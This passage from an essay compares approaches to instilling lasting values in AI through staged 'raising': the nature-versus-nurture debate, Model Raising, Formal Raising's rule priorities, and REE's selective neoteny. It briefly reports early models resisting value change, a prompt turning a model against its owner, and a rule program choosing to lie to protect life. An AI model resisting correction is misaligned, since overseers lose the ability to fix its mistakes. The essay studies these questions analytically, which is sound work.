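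His argument rests on how conditional responses work. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything that an always-furry animal needs, plus a way to sense cold and grow fur in response. Someone who sees only the cold and the fur may think the cold alone produced the fur. In the same way, a child who responds to kindness with kindness needs inherited machinery for doing so. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of broken languages also turn it into a language with full grammar, which shows that they don't simply copy their surroundings.

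An AI would not respond to a good upbringing as a child does unless its design made it do so. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which would keep that goal even if loving parents raised it. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI that is kind in all circumstances than one that becomes kind if people raise it well.

Supporters of raising AI can reply that a language model does have machinery for learning from its surroundings. Training changes its weights according to the text it receives, and the timing experiments show that the order and content of that text affect the result. This is good evidence that upbringing makes a difference to a machine, but Yudkowsky doesn't deny that. He accepts that an AI has to get some information from its environment, and argues that the hard part is designing how it responds.

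Scott Viteri and Steven Byrnes pursued this disagreement in an online exchange. Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, training matters more than network design. Networks that perform well tend to form similar concepts. Image classifiers, for instance, develop units that detect curves. Values are made of concepts, so Viteri expects the same pressures to produce similar values. He even expects octopuses advanced enough to invent modern AI to have fairly human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale. But he doesn't think developers can rely on this, since an AI could become powerful enough to destroy people before it became wise.

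Byrnes replied that a childhood depends on what the child is motivated to do. He imagined a chess program that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. Living there doesn't give it a child's upbringing. Most children play with others because they want to, and a programmer who gives an AI that desire has already determined much of its nature. Viteri agreed that programmers have to build something in, but thought they could intervene only lightly, by shaping how the system interacts with its environment.

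Byrnes also imagined a system trained only to predict learning from a loving mother. It would learn to predict her words rather than answer as her child, so if she said "How are" and paused, it would continue with "you doing, my sweet child?" The psychologist Alison Gopnik's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) also contrasts children with machines, using stories of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

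Model Raising avoids the problem of the mother by writing both sides of the conversation. When the grandfather explains kindness, the text also contains the learner's agreement, so a model that imitates the learner will agree without an inherited tendency to accept a grandfather's advice. This makes the method more like writing a character than raising a child. Its success depends on whether the model keeps acting as that character, which research on children can't establish.

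Even if AI systems were more like children, raising them in stages wouldn't guarantee lasting values, because upbringing influences human values but doesn't determine them. Yudkowsky points out that Soviet indoctrination failed to produce selfless workers, and that many people who were abused as children grow up to be good adults.

### When the early values are wrong

So far, the case for raising AI has assumed that the values being taught are worth keeping. Aydin and colleagues want values that are hard to remove, but a method that achieves this would preserve mistaken values equally well. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* examines a reason to expect such mistakes. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped human values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are right, so people should revise some of them. If so, an AI that keeps today's values could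 be keeping errors.

The alternative is to let later experience or later developers revise the values. But this also lets them replace a good rule with a bad one. Let *p* be the chance that an early rule is wrong, *r* the chance that revision corrects a wrong rule, and *q* the chance that it spoils a right one. A permanent rule ends up wrong with probability *p*. For a revisable rule, the figure is:

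chance of ending up wrong = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)q

Suppose *p* is 10%, *r* is 50% and *q* is 2%. The revisable rule ends up wrong 6.8% of the time, so the revisable rule is better. If *q* rises to 10%, it ends up wrong 14% of the time, and the permanent rule is better.

The two mistakes can also do different amounts of harm. Losing a good rule against helping to make weapons might do 100 times as much harm as keeping a bad one. If keeping a bad rule does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.1 units for the permanent rule and, with *q* at 2%, 1.85 units for the revisable rule, even though the revisable rule is less likely to end up wrong. A developer could therefore reasonably make a few rules very hard to change and leave the rest open to revision.

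*q* depends largely on who can make the revisions. An agent that retrains itself on customers' ratings probably has a high *q*, because customers may reward it for breaking a good rule. A developer who tests each proposed change can lower *q*, but the developer also needs the system to accept correction. Stronger values in general don't guarantee that it will, as Minder and colleagues' early models showed on dilemmas about resisting change.

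Aydin and colleagues treat permanence mainly as a commercial problem. They concede that customers may want a neutral model they can adapt to many purposes, but ask what such a product is worth if a simple prompt can turn it against its owner. They also say developers may not need to write the values out, because a model could absorb them from the text as children do. But a mistake in a value that nobody has written down is harder to find, and correcting it may mean rewriting a great deal of text.

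### What to fix and what to leave open

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, would keep the values in an explicit list. Each rule has a priority and may also be strict. To choose between two actions, a program takes these steps:

1. If only one action breaks a strict rule, reject it.
2. Otherwise, start at the highest priority and count how many rules each action breaks at that level.
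3. At the first level where the counts differ, choose the action that breaks fewer rules.
4. If the counts never differ, report that the rules can't decide, so that a person can.

In one example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would break the rule on protecting life, which has priority 100, while lying would break the rule on truthfulness, which has priority 50. The program therefore chooses to lie, although nobody has written an exception for lying to save a life.

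A strict rule can also produce a result its writers may not want. In the example list, the rule against discrimination is strict but the rule on protecting life is not. If the only way to save someone used a criterion that counted as discriminatory, the program would reject that option and let the person die. Drechsler and Plump present the ordering only as an illustration, and anyone reading the list can find and correct this problem, which would be much harder if the value were spread across a network's weights.

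A rule that is strict in each decision can still be changed later. Drechsler and Plump want a specification that developers can inspect and update in numbered versions, with security rules that let only authenticated teachers change the priorities. The guarantee holds only if the situation is described correctly, because the program doesn't work out for itself whether an action endangers life or manipulates someone. They also propose using the program's verdicts in training, but they demonstrate only the program, not a model trained with it.

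Daniel Golden's design for artificial agents, REE, lets some parts of the agent harden while others stay able to change. *Developmental Curriculum and Staged Training* calls this selective neoteny, after the biological term for keeping juvenile features into adulthood. Routine movements and predictions about familiar places can harden because they benefit from speed and stability. Social understanding and goals stay plastic, and moral learning does too, but it can change only slowly.

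| Proposal | What becomes fixed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Model Raising | Values, through their links with knowledge and skills | No stated method for revising values |
| Formal Raising | Strict rules, within each decision | The list of rules, for authorised people |
| REE | Routine movement and familiar predictions | Goals and social understanding, with slower moral learning |

Golden's self-published plan also specifies gated stages, in which an infant agent meets reduced hazards and moves on only when it has formed goals and its behaviour is no longer close to random. A self-published report on another system, Twins V3, compares two networks that grew from random noise, one of them with weak built-in principles. Neither report uses repeated runs and matched controls to test whether early principles last through opposing training.

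Even with Golden's division, slow plasticity protects a moral rule against a brief run of bad experiences but delays a needed correction just as much. If the weights that hold the rule learn at a hundredth of the usual rate, they need roughly 100 times as many training steps to move the same distance. The designer still has to decide which experiences may change the rule, and who checks them.
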